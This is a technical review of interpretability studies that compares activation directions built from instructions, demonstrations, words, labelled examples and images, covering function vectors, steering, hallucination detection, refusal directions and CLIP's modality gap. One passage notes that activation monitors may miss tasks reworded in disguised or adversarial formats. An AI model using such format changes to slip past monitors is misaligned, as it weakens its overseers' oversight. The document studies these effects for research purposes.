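The top 20 attention heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations had 7 heads in common in each of the two 3B models, and 4 in each of the two 8B models. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the models mostly use different heads for the two kinds of prompt.

The overlap is small but far above chance. Two random sets of 20 heads would share about 0.6 heads on average in the 3B models, which have 672 heads, and about 0.4 in the 8B models, which have 1,024. The real sets share at least ten times as many. "Partly overlapping", a phrase the researchers also use, is a fairer description than "distinct".

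Like a cosine, overlap needs a ceiling, which here is the overlap between two sets of heads found from the same kind of prompt. If the recipe picked different heads each time it ran, even those two sets would not match. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to worry about this. It fitted a scaling factor between 0 and 1 to every head in four Llama models to find which heads a task needs. On questions about syntax, 68 to 73% of heads supported the task in at least one of ten runs, but fewer than 2% did in all ten. The models seem to contain several sets of heads that can each perform the task.

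Davidson and colleagues' selection of heads seems more stable, because the top instruction heads changed little between short and long instructions or between the three kinds of uninformative text. They also tested heads one at a time, so they did not have to choose between interchangeable sets. Despite the redundancy they found, Nam and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about instructions and demonstrations. By adjusting heads, they could suppress a model's ability to use one without disrupting its ability to use the other.

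Davidson and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the average outputs of the heads that instructions and demonstrations share. Outputs for short and long instructions were more similar to each other than outputs for instructions were to those for demonstrations. All of these similarities tended to rise in later layers.

### Swapping heads and activations

Building a function vector involves choosing a list of heads and recording their outputs on a set of prompts. Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors by choosing heads with one kind of prompt and recording outputs on the other. All mixed vectors did worse than matched ones. However, instruction heads recorded on demonstrations lost less accuracy than demonstration heads recorded on instructions, except in the shuffled-answer test on base models.

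They suggest that the asymmetry arises because instructions draw on heads that play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while demonstrations rely on heads that are less useful for instructions. To support this, they compare the average effect of the top 20 heads on each kind of prompt. The table gives these effects for the two post-trained models, in percentage points added to the probability of the right answer.

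| Heads chosen with | Tested on | Llama-3.2 3B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Demonstrations | 2.56 | 1.47 |
| Instructions | Demonstrations | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Demonstrations | Instructions | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Instructions | Instructions | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Instruction heads have a larger effect on demonstrations than demonstration heads have on instructions (0.37 against 0.19 in the 8B model), but effects on demonstrations are generally larger. The order reverses when each effect is measured as a share of what the best heads achieve. Across the four main models, instruction heads achieve 16 to 25% of the demonstration heads' effect on demonstrations, while demonstration heads achieve 28 to 50% of the instruction heads' effect on instructions. These scores therefore do not show which set of heads is more general, and the case for an asymmetry depends on the accuracy of the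 mixed vectors.

The table also shows that the best demonstration heads are individually stronger than the best instruction heads. Information from instructions seems to be spread over more heads, so a sum of 20 heads captures less of it.

### The effect of post-training

Demonstration vectors worked in nearly all the models, with or without post-training, while instruction vectors were much more effective in post-trained models. In the OLMo-2 7B family, which has public versions from each stage of training, instruction vectors improved after the model was trained to imitate good answers and again after it was trained on preferences between answers. A final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference.

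Base OLMo-2 7B could already follow instructions on these simple tasks, answering 82% of queries correctly with an instruction in the prompt, compared with 84% for the final model. Since post-training barely changed this ability, it may instead have gathered the information into heads where the recipe can detect it. In the Llama models, the heads used only for instructions were several layers deeper than the demonstration heads before post-training and at about the same depth afterward, although the number of shared heads stayed the same.

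A base model can also use a vector it does not produce well itself. Adding instruction vectors from post-trained models to the matching base models raised accuracy nearly to the post-trained level in three of them, but the Llama-3.2 models gained little or got slightly worse.

### A shared task vector in vision-language models

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied three models that accept both text and images, and argue that instructions, text examples and image examples all lead to a shared task vector.

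Their method is simpler. They give the model a task and record the whole activation at one layer, at the last separator token, just before the model would answer. They then give it a new query with no task and replace the activation at the same layer and position with the recorded one. They use separate queries to choose the layer and do not select attention heads.

The test covered six tasks, such as naming the capital of a country or the colour of a food. With vectors built from five text examples, models answered image queries correctly 31 to 51% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 14% for picking the most common answer among the examples. With the same text examples in the prompt instead, they were right only 9 to 18% of the time, often because they described the image.

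They tested instructions on Idefics2, the best of the three models. The instruction vector did about as well as a vector from five examples, and averaging the two improved on the examples alone by 18% (probably percentage points, as in the paper's other comparisons). Averaging does not make the vector longer, so this gain avoids the problem that Davidson and colleagues found with adding vectors. Some of the gain could still come from cancelling noise, because a vector from five examples depends on which five the researchers drew. Consistent with this, accuracy varied less with the average.

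That comparison ignored capitalization, which examples show but the instructions did not mention. In another test, which apparently counted capitalization, instruction vectors averaged 39%, compared with 51% for text examples in the main results. Examples show the form of an answer as well as the task, so a researcher who scores form will see a larger gap between instructions and examples.

Multiplying the vectors by the unembedding matrix shows a similar difference for the food-colour task. The examples vector promotes possible answers ("yellow", "pink" and "green"), while the instruction vector promotes the name of the category ("colors", "color" and "colour"), even though both can make the model name a food's colour. For the capital task, both kinds of vector promote "city" and "headquarters".

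### Whether the two results conflict

The two teams' measurements agree more than their conclusions do. Both found that an instruction can produce a vector that triggers the task, and that combining it with a vector from examples often helps. Only Davidson and colleagues tested whether the same heads produce both vectors. Different heads can write similar information into the residual stream, and a recording of the whole activation would include that information whichever heads wrote it.

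*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* describes the two recipes as alternative accounts of how demonstrations specify a task, but in practice they may capture much the same thing. When *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) compared them on demonstrations, both produced vectors that transferred the task in similar ways, and both worked mainly when the vectors were taken from the separator tokens. The similarity has limits, since the researchers could not get function vectors to work on bare queries in Gemma 3.

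Luo and colleagues' tests of instructions also do not fully support their word "shared", because two vectors can have the same effect and still point in different directions. A plot of their vectors shows text examples and image examples of one task grouped together, but it leaves out instructions, and they report no cosine between an instruction vector and an examples vector. Such a cosine would need a careful baseline, because vectors for mismatched tasks had an average cosine of 0.58 when they compared language models with the vision-language models built from them.

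A third study, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), found both shared and separate parts within one model. Yang, Li and colleagues multiplied each attention head's output by the unembedding matrix and looked for words that describe the task. In Llama-3.1 8B, one head promotes "opposite" and "reverse" when the prompt asks for the antonym of "push". It promotes the same words when the prompt contains only pairs such as "narrow: wide", so the model produces something close to a word for the task from examples alone.

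On average across 17 tasks, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and demonstrations. The figure depends on a loose criterion, under which a head qualifies if one of its top ten words is on a list of task words in at least 10% of prompts. A stronger test was to copy the heads' average outputs into a bare query. Outputs from instructions and from demonstrations raised accuracy by similar amounts, but outputs from a related task, such as naming a currency instead of a capital, did not.

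These heads are mostly different from the ones that make up function vectors, and they account for 10 to 90% of performance, depending on the task. So whether instructions and demonstrations seem to agree depends largely on which heads researchers look for. A search for heads that name the task finds mostly shared ones, while a search for heads that most improve the answer finds mostly separate ones.

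Yang and colleagues also found examples that conveyed the wrong task. They wanted the model to name a product's maker, but one demonstration paired the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, which is both its maker and its country. When asked about the Bluesmobile, a Dodge car from a film, the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Prompts with ambiguous pairs like this activated the heads for "country" more and those for "company" less. An instruction to name the maker would have avoided this ambiguity.

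### Changing only the format of the examples

Instructions and demonstrations also differ in format, and that alone could make their vectors differ. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) measured the effect of format using only demonstrations. They presented each of seven concepts, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals, as English questions and answers, as questions and answers in another language, and as English multiple choice. They built function vectors in four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

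Function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts, while vectors for different concepts from the same type of prompt were nearly identical, with an average cosine of 0.90 in Llama-3.1 70B. So the multiple-choice vector for "antonym" is much closer to the multiple-choice vector for "synonym" than to the open-ended vector for "antonym". The pattern remained when the multiple-choice prompts asked for a word instead of a letter.

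The researchers then looked for heads that represent a concept the same way in every format. For each head, they calculated the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They ranked the heads by how closely high similarity matched pairs that shared a concept, whatever the format, then summed the outputs of the top heads to get what they call a concept vector. In each of the four models, none of the top five concept vector heads was among the top five function vector heads.

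To compare antonym vectors from instructions with those from demonstrations, researchers gave Llama-3.1 70B a prompt with three pairs of English antonyms, two translations from English to French, and then the word "salty". Without an added vector, the model favoured translation, giving a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added antonym vectors from each format and recorded which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

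| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| French questions | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| English multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The function vector from French questions pushed the model towards "su" and "dou", which begin the French antonyms "sucré" and "doux". The one from multiple-choice questions made the model open a bracket, as it would before choosing option (a) or (b). The concept vector favoured "sweet" every time.

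This example makes the concept vector look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers used antonyms to tune the steering strength and the number of heads, and had chosen the heads for being consistent across these same formats. A test with Spanish antonyms is more reassuring. Concept vectors from English prompts steered the model towards the Spanish antonym of a Spanish word, so they seem to encode "antonym" while the prompt determines the language.

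Across concepts, concept vectors generally steered less strongly than function vectors when the formats matched. They could strengthen a task that the prompt already suggested, but they had almost no effect on a bare query. Copying head outputs between formats also identified function vector heads, and never the top concept vector heads, as the ones that drive the answer.

In that copying experiment, copying one head's output from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones raised the probability of the right answer by as much as 23 points. Copying in the opposite direction raised it by at most 2. Multiple-choice outputs therefore contain something that helps the model answer open-ended questions, even though the cosines between the vectors are near zero.

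For example, suppose the first two entries of a vector record the format and the last two record the concept. The antonym vector is (3, 0, 1, 0) for open questions and (0, 3, 1, 0) for multiple choice, and the synonym vector for open questions is (3, 0, 0, 1). The two antonym vectors have a cosine of only 0.10, even though their concept part, (1, 0), is the same. The antonym and synonym vectors for open questions have a cosine of 0.90. Opiełka and colleagues conclude from the near-perpendicular vectors that function vectors have no linear concept component in common across formats. But they did not first subtract what all concepts in a format share, so their cosines cannot establish this.

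### How much of the gap is format

If changing the format of demonstrations can make function vectors for the same concept almost perpendicular, format may also explain part of the gap between instructions and demonstrations. In Davidson and colleagues' experiment, a demonstration prompt contains ten questions with answers before the query, while an instruction prompt contains a sentence or a short paragraph and no example answers. The prompts also differ in length and layout.

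The counts of shared heads support the same conclusion. Opiełka and colleagues listed the ten most influential heads for each format in Llama-3.1 70B. Three heads were on all three lists, and six of the ten for multiple choice were on no other list. Multiple choice therefore shared at most 40% of its top heads with the open-ended formats, although every prompt used demonstrations. The overlap between instructions and demonstrations was 20 to 35%. The comparison is rough because the models and list lengths differ, but a change of format seems able to produce a gap of about that size.

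Small changes in layout reduce accuracy less than switching to multiple choice does. Todd and colleagues tried their GPT-J vectors on 20 other templates, with different labels and separators around the questions and answers. Accuracy on bare queries averaged 40.0%, lower than the 57.5% with the original template but far above the 6.2% without a vector. Switching to multiple choice changes what the model must do to answer, which could be why it has a larger effect.

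The best evidence that format does not fully explain the difference between instruction and demonstration vectors comes from post-training. Both kinds of prompt kept the same layout across the OLMo models, although the researchers chose the best instructions for each model separately. Demonstration vectors worked at every stage, while instruction vectors improved with post-training. Layout alone cannot explain why only the instruction vectors changed, unless post-training mainly taught the model to read prompts laid out as instructions. Separating the effect of format from that of the kind of specification would require prompts that vary each independently.

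Either cause of the gap creates a similar problem for a monitor. Davidson and colleagues warn that a vector taken from one way of presenting a task may miss the same task presented differently, especially in disguised or adversarial requests. Opiełka and colleagues' results suggest looking for heads that respond consistently across formats, even if they are poor at steering, because a monitor only needs to read the model's activations.

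## Comparing words that control an answer with examples that detect a state

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, the study in which steering with a perfect detector backfired, compares directions built from output words with a direction built from labelled questions. Galeone and colleagues asked whether a model that detects that an entity is invented also uses that information to decline to answer.

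### Three directions for invented entities

They wrote 50 questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matched questions about real ones. They ran both sets through the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and activation vectors with 2,304 entries. One direction is the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the last token of the prompt. The other two directions contrast the unembedding vectors of words that might begin an answer or appear in it.

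| Direction | Positive side | Negative side |
|---|---|---|
| Example-derived detector | Activations on invented entities | Activations on real entities |
| Word-derived detector | "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It", "This" | "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo", "1" |
| Refusal direction | "No", "cannot", "doesn't", "I" | "The", "Yes", "is", "It" |

The researchers chose "The" and "In" because the model's fabricated answers most often began with these words, as in "The capital of Norlandia is".

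Both detectors separated invented from real entities with an AUROC of about 1, and a trained linear probe reached 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. The task may be easier than it sounds, because made-up names look odd. The length of the name's embedding, which the model looks up before any layer runs, was enough to classify 83% of the questions correctly. But one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993, so the model seems to represent how familiar an entity is.

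The cosine between the two detectors was only 0.11. The word-derived detector had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction, and the example-derived detector had a cosine of −0.06 with it. The chance level is about 0.02.

Even the 0.12 may reflect the word lists more than the model. "I" is on the positive side of both contrasts, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If all rows had the same length and were perpendicular, the shared words would contribute (1 + 1 − 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.05 to the product of the two directions. Dividing by their lengths, √(2/5) and √(2/4), gives a cosine of 0.11. Galeone and colleagues found values between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and argue that this consistency rules out an artefact of word choice. But they used the same lists in every model, so the overlap would shift all four values the same way.

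### Why the example-derived direction increased fabrication

Without steering, the model fabricated answers to about 70% of 100 questions about invented entities. Adding the word-derived detector at layers 20 to 25 cut this to about 40%, without making the model refuse any of 50 real questions. Adding the example-derived detector made the model fabricate more.

Galeone and colleagues trace the problem to the model's tendency to copy names. At layer 25, the unembedding turns the activation for the Norlandia question into a 99% probability for "Nor", the start of the name. The part of the activation along the detection direction is typically about one-twelfth the size of the rest, and removing it barely changed the prediction.

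This explains why the detection signal has little influence on the output, but not why adding the example-derived direction backfires. The reported measurements suggest a simpler reason. At layer 25, activations on invented entities are on average 24.9 units lower along the refusal direction than activations on real ones. The example-derived direction is the average activation on invented entities minus the average on real ones, so it points slightly away from refusal. Adding it pushes the model further towards fabricating, which is what it already mostly does with invented entities.

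The other reported numbers fit this account. Invented entities score 49.8 units higher than real ones on the word-derived detector, so the two gaps have a ratio of 2 to −1. The example-derived direction has cosines of 0.11 and −0.06 with the same two directions, which is nearly the same ratio.

If this is right, a similar direction should increase refusals in a model that usually declines such questions. Sadeghi and Becker asked three models 4,000 trivia questions and built an "unknown" direction by subtracting the average activation on questions the model answered correctly at least once in six attempts from the average on questions it never answered correctly. Before steering, the models abstained on 68 to 92% of the questions they never answered correctly. Steering towards "unknown" raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied, compared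 with 1 to 9 points for a random direction with the same effect on unrelated text. Where the model repeated the same wrong answer, abstention rose by only 2 to 5 points.

Both studies built a direction for something the model does not know, and in both, steering strengthened the model's usual response to it. Building a direction from wrong answers alone would have been a more direct test, but Sadeghi and Becker did not do this.

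### Rotating the detector by 15 degrees

Galeone and colleagues then tried to combine detection with control by rotating the word-derived detector towards refusal:

d(θ) = cos θ · d_det + sin θ · d_⊥.

Here d_det is the detector and d_⊥ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it, rescaled to length 1. After a rotation of 15 degrees, the direction has a cosine of 0.97 with the original detector, and its cosine with refusal rises from 0.12 to 0.37. The rotated direction was tested on 115 new questions, including harder ones such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", where nothing about the name shows that the treaty is invented.

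| Questions | Refused without steering | Refused with the rotated direction |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names (30) | 40% | 73% |
| Plausible inventions (30) | 13% | 60% |
| Real entities (55) | 0 | 1 question |

The improvement is large and has little downside, but it may not come from the rotation. The test compared the rotated direction only with no steering, and the unrotated detector had already reduced fabrication on another set of questions. In a pilot with 20 invented entities, the model refused 60% of the time without steering, 85% with the unrotated detector and 90% after the 15-degree rotation, so the rotation added one refusal. Steering with only the perpendicular part of the refusal direction gave 80%.

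These results also weaken the claim that detection and control are separate here, because the word-derived detector has an AUROC of about 1 and steers reasonably well. It was likely to steer because the researchers built it from words that open cautious answers.

### A direction that detects and controls output format

Galeone and colleagues present output format as a clear case of one direction both controlling an answer and detecting a state. When they asked for JSON, a structured data format, the model always wrapped its answer in a code fence, which begins with three backticks. When they explicitly told it not to use fences, it never did. They built the direction by subtracting the unembedding row for the backticks from the row for an opening brace, the first character of unfenced JSON.

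Adding this direction at layers 20 to 25 removed the fence from every answer to the 32 arithmetic questions, and every answer stayed valid and correct. The effect was abrupt, with every answer fenced at strengths below 2.5 and none at strengths above 3.5. None of 100 random directions had any effect. The direction also separated activations that led to fenced answers from those that led to unfenced ones, with an AUROC of about 1.

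Near the last layer, this agreement follows almost directly from how the model chooses a token. If a is the final activation, and we ignore the normalisation step, reading the direction gives

(u_brace − u_fence) · a,

which is the log-odds of starting with a brace instead of a fence. Adding the direction raises the same log-odds. A probe that reads the model's next move and a vector that changes it can therefore be identical.

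A direction built from examples of fenced and unfenced runs was nearly perpendicular to this one. Much of the difference probably comes from the prompts, because only one of the two sets contained the instruction against fences, and a difference in means would pick up that instruction too.

### Why the cosine does not predict steerability

Galeone and colleagues reject using a high cosine between a detector and a control direction as evidence that a team can steer with the detector. When they compared a detector built from examples with a control direction built from words, the cosine was near chance for both format and invented entities, even though format is easy to steer. The apparent cosine of 1 for format comes from using the same vector as both detector and control direction.

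They also point out that different vectors can detect the same state. Their two detectors for invented entities are nearly perpendicular but work about equally well, so a detector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction depends on which one a researcher builds.

Results from other models also call for caution. Llama 3.2 1B refused every question about invented entities, although the cosine between its word-derived detector and refusal direction was 0.20. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, steering with the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 93% on 15 questions. Gemma 2 9B resisted the steering that had worked in the 2B model, although its cosine of 0.13 was almost the same as the 2B model's.

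Galeone and colleagues suggest checking instead whether the direction that steers also works as a detector. The format direction does, but the refusal direction detects invented entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. This test is more sensible, but two behaviours are not enough to establish it, and the result depends on which steering direction a researcher tries.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction that both detects unfamiliar entities and steers the same model's answers. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They sorted players, films, songs and cities by whether Gemma 2 2B could recall facts about them, then picked the direction that responded most consistently to the unknown ones. Adding it made the chat version refuse almost all of 100 questions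 about unknown entities. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The choice of layer may explain why steering worked for Ferrando and colleagues when similar attempts by Galeone and colleagues did not. Galeone and colleagues amplified a dictionary direction for unrecognised names by up to 50 times at layer 22, and refusals did not change. Ferrando and colleagues found that directions for unfamiliarity were most distinct around layer 9, and they steered at the entity's last token and the tokens that end the question. This reduced attention to the entity in later attention heads, including those that retrieve facts about it. By layer 22, most of that retrieval has probably finished. Ferrando and colleagues also steered much more strongly, with a vector about twice as long as the activation, compared with about a fifth of its length in Galeone and colleagues' main experiments.

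### The words name a response

Galeone and colleagues' study is limited as a comparison of words and examples mainly because its words do not name the concept in its examples. "Cannot" and "Unfortunately" belong to a response, while the examples differ in a state, whether the entity exists. The study therefore covers only two of the four combinations, words for a response and examples for a state.

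| What the direction represents | Built from words | Built from examples |
|---|---|---|
| State: the entity is invented | Not tested | Example-derived detector |
| Response: declining to answer | Word-derived detector and refusal direction | Not tested |

Contrasting "fictional" with "real" would give a word-derived direction for the state. To get an example-derived direction for the response, a researcher could take only questions about invented entities and subtract the average activation before a fabricated answer from the average before a refusal. Without these two directions, a researcher can't tell whether the low cosines come from the difference between words and examples, the difference between a state and a response, or both.

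Research on harmful requests shows that the difference between a state and a response can be enough to make two directions differ. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) built directions for harmfulness and refusal in OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The harm direction, a difference in means between harmful and harmless requests, clearly separated the two kinds of request but had a cosine of only 0.16 with the refusal direction.

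The LessWrong post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* describes a causal test of the same distinction. The researchers built both directions from examples, then appended a question like "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless requests. Steering towards harmfulness changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence than the first because "No" is also a typical refusal word, so a refusal direction could promote it regardless of whether the model judges the request harmful.

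Examples can also combine a state with a response. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) built one direction by comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, which differ in both the harmfulness of the request and the response. It built another by comparing refused harmless requests with answered harmless ones, which differ only in the response. A researcher might call either one "the refusal direction", but their cosine was about 0.10. Sampling noise cannot explain the low cosine, since directions from random subsets of the first comparison had an average cosine of 0.96 with the direction from the full set.

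### A concept's name against a trained vector

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) avoids the confusion between a state and a response. It studies out-of-context reasoning, a model's ability to draw conclusions from facts scattered through its training data. The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on input–output pairs for mathematical functions hidden behind random six-letter codenames. After training on pairs for 3x + 2, for example, the model could describe that function in words or code.

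The researchers found that they could produce this ability without changing the model's weights, by training a single vector on examples and adding it wherever the codename appeared. They also built a "naive" vector from the function's known description, by averaging activations over many uses of a phrase such as "divide by four" and subtracting the activation on the codename. Both vectors were meant to make the model treat the codename as the function, and both worked when added in early layers.

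Even so, the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity to the naive ones. A function's trained vector was no closer to its own naive vector than to the naive vectors of other functions. Taken alone, this would suggest that the model can represent the same function in two quite different ways.

But when Wang and colleagues retrained the vector for one function five times from different random starting points, the five vectors also had low cosine similarities with each other. The trained vectors are therefore a poor standard for judging whether the naive vector is right. A difference in means is usually much more repeatable, as Braun found.

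Part of the disagreement between runs could come from their starting points. Each run began with a random vector of length 1, and training did not penalize the vector's length, so any parts that do not affect the output would largely remain. Suppose every run adds the naive vector, with length 0.5, to a different random start. Two trained vectors would then have a cosine of only about 0.25/1.25 = 0.20, even though both runs had learned the same thing, and each would have a cosine of about 0.45 with the naive vector.

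The same calculation still leaves some evidence of a difference, because runs that share only the naive direction should have a higher cosine with the naive vector than with each other. Averaging the vectors from many runs would cancel much of the random part and make the comparison with the naive vector more informative. It would also show whether the average moves closer to its own function's naive vector than to those of the other functions.

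An earlier report from the same project, *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness*, shows that the training method also affects the resulting vector. The researchers used one set of 288 multiple-choice questions to make Gemma 3 12B prefer safe options. They trained one vector directly and got another by training a small adjustment to one layer's weights and averaging what it added to the activations. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

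The averaged vector's closest output words included "cautious" and "limiting", even though the training examples did not label any option as safe. The directly trained vector's closest words included "titleImageUrl" and "JDBC". The cosine similarities between the vectors and these words were all between about 0.06 and 0.10, near the highest we would expect by chance among the model's roughly 260,000 tokens. The shared meaning of the averaged vector's words is therefore better evidence of what that vector represents than the size of the cosines.

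### When reading and writing directions should differ

Adding a small vector v to an activation changes an output score by about g · v, where g is the score's sensitivity to each entry of the activation. A good steering vector needs a large product with g, while a probe can use information that doesn't affect the output. The two are most likely to match when the concept is a choice between tokens that the model is about to make, as with the brace and the fence. For a state such as "this entity is invented", g depends on how later layers use that information.

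A probe and a steering vector should also differ when examples of the same class vary widely. Sadeghi and Becker show this most cleanly, because they kept the concept and the labelled examples fixed and changed only whether the direction was used for probing or steering. In all six of their combinations of model and concept, the best probe was not the best steering direction. This held when they used the same kind of text for probing and steering, and in 59 of 60 combinations across layers. Directions near the probing optimum had cosines of just 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference in means.

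The reason is that, as in the earlier two-entry example, a good probe cancels variation that both classes share. Multiplying an ideal linear discriminant by the covariance matrix undoes this and recovers the direction of the difference in means, which in that example was (1, 0):

[[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] · (1, −0.9) = (0.19, 0).

A low cosine between a probe and a steering vector is therefore expected even when both represent the same concept.

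The directions for detecting and producing a concept can differ more when they are built from different sources. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) detected 175 concepts from activations and used the unembedding to find which entries help produce each concept. The rankings of entries for detection and for production were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.11. Steering with the entries chosen using the unembedding produced the intended concept in fluent text 60 to 77% of the time. Because detection used activations and production used the unembedding, this comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the sources and how much comes from detecting a concept rather than producing it.

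The gap can also vary by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* (2026) found that the cosine between harmfulness and refusal directions peaked around layer 12 and fell in layers 20 to 28. A cosine measured at one layer may not hold at another. A fair test would compare two probes or two steering vectors, one built from words and the other from labeled examples, where the words and labels specify the same state or response.

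## Comparing text with images of the same concept

A photograph of a sad person is an example of sadness that contains no words, so models that process both text and images let researchers compare naming a concept with showing it. But text and images enter the network in different forms, and researchers have to separate the effects of this from any real difference in how the model represents the concept.

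### A text embedding as an image classifier

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, called an embedding, and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Its training set had 400 million images with captions, according to Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025), in *Cross the Gap*. Training takes a batch of N pairs, rescales every vector to length 1, and adjusts both networks so that each image has a higher cosine with its own caption than with the others. If xᵢ is the vector for image i and yⱼ the vector for caption j, training raises

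exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ),

and does the same with the roles of images and captions reversed. The constant τ, called the temperature, is 0.01 by the end of training.

Suppose a photo of a dog has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with the only other caption. The first term is e⁵ ≈ 148 times the second, so the fraction is about 0.99. If the cosines were 0.10 and 0.05 instead, the fraction would be the same. Training therefore requires a matching caption to have a higher cosine with the image than the other captions do, but that cosine can still be low.

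To classify a new photo with CLIP, a researcher embeds the photo and the texts "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", then picks the text whose embedding has the higher cosine similarity to the photo's. Each text embedding acts as a probe built from words. Building the dog probe requires no labelled photos of dogs, although CLIP learned what "dog" looks like from captions, which are a loose kind of label.

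The usual probe built from examples is a concept activation vector (CAV). It is the weight vector of a linear classifier trained to distinguish a vision model's activations for images that show the concept from its activations for images that lack it.

### The modality gap

CLIP's image and text embeddings share one space but occupy separate regions of it. Liang, Zhang and colleagues named this the modality gap in *Mind the Gap* (2022). They embedded 5,000 images and their captions, averaged each set, and found the two averages were 0.82 apart. For comparison, two points on opposite sides of a sphere of radius 1 are 2 apart.

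Their explanation begins with an untrained network, whose random weights map all inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, a common vision network, the outputs for pairs of images had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Different random weights produce different cones, even for the same inputs, so the outputs of CLIP's image and text networks lie in separate cones before training.

Training then keeps the image and text embeddings apart. When Liang and colleagues moved a trained model's image and text embeddings towards each other, the training loss rose. They also trained small CLIP models from scratch. With ordinary random starting weights, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. When they rotated the text embeddings to overlap with the image embeddings at the start, training still produced a gap of 0.75.

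Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, argue that the training objective alone creates the gap. They replaced CLIP's text network with a second image network, made the two networks' embeddings overlap, and then trained the networks on pairs of identical images. A linear classifier's accuracy at identifying which network had produced an embedding rose from 50% before training to 100% after.

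This shows that a gap does not require two modalities. It does not explain the size of CLIP's gap, because Fahim and colleagues' measure of the distance between the averages rose only from 0 to 0.06. A small but consistent shift is enough to separate thousands of examples perfectly in 512 dimensions. Mismatched captions may account for some of the rest of CLIP's gap. Fahim and colleagues' data had no mismatched pairs, and when Liang and colleagues removed such pairs from a simulation, the loss stopped pushing the two sets apart.

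The best gap size for classification depends on the dataset. Liang and colleagues found that narrowing the gap raised CLIP's accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 56.5%, while widening it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of images of everyday objects and animals, from 90.1% to 90.8%.

### How subtraction removes a constant offset

Suppose the first entry of an activation records mood, the second is high for all text, and the third is high for all images:

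| Input | Activation |
|---|---|
| Happy sentence | (1, 4, 0) |
| Sad sentence | (−1, 4, 0) |
| Happy photo | (1, 0, 4) |
| Sad photo | (−1, 0, 4) |

Happy minus sad is (2, 0, 0) for both sentences and photos, so the two directions have a cosine of 1. However, the happy sentence and the happy photo have a cosine of 1/17 ≈ 0.06, while the happy photo and the sad photo have a cosine of 15/17 ≈ 0.88. A researcher who looked only at these last two cosines might wrongly conclude that the model represents happiness differently in text and images.

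The subtraction has to be done within one modality. If the researcher subtracts the average of all four activations, (0, 2, 2), the happy sentence becomes (1, 2, −2) and the happy photo becomes (1, −2, 2). Their cosine is then −0.78, even more misleading than the raw value.

The same pattern appears in UniAR, one of the models in which Zeng and colleagues compared text and image vectors. In its middle layers, the average happy image is 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as it is from the average sad image. After rescaling the activations and subtracting the midpoint between text and images, the researchers found a cosine of −0.34 between happy images and happy sentences. The happy-minus-sad directions for text and images had a cosine of 0.47, which is far above chance but well below 1, so a constant offset explains only part of the difference between text and images.

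An offset also has little effect on which caption CLIP chooses, for the same reason that adding one vector to every unembedding row leaves a language model's predictions unchanged. It can change the order of the captions slightly, but only because of the rescaling to length 1.

A second problem remains after subtraction. Mistretta and colleagues point out that CLIP's training compares images with captions but never two captions with each other. Two captions that are both 70 degrees from an image could be anywhere from 0 to 140 degrees apart. Training therefore controls the difference between the embeddings of "happy" and "sad" only indirectly.

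### Getting image concept vectors from text

CLIP's text embeddings work with CLIP's own image network, but a researcher may want to study a vision model that has never processed text. In 2023, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, in *Text2Concept*, connected such models to CLIP with a single linear layer. The longer version of the paper, *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023), gives the details. If f(x) is the vision model's activation for image x and g(x) is CLIP's image embedding, the method finds the matrix W and vector b that minimise the average of

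‖Wᵀf(x) + b − g(x)‖²

over the images in ImageNet, a large photo collection. It uses none of the labels. The researcher can then compare the mapped activation with the text embedding t of any concept. The product of the two is

t·(Wᵀf(x) + b) = (Wt)·f(x) + t·b,

so Wt is a concept vector in the vision model's own space, built without any labelled images.

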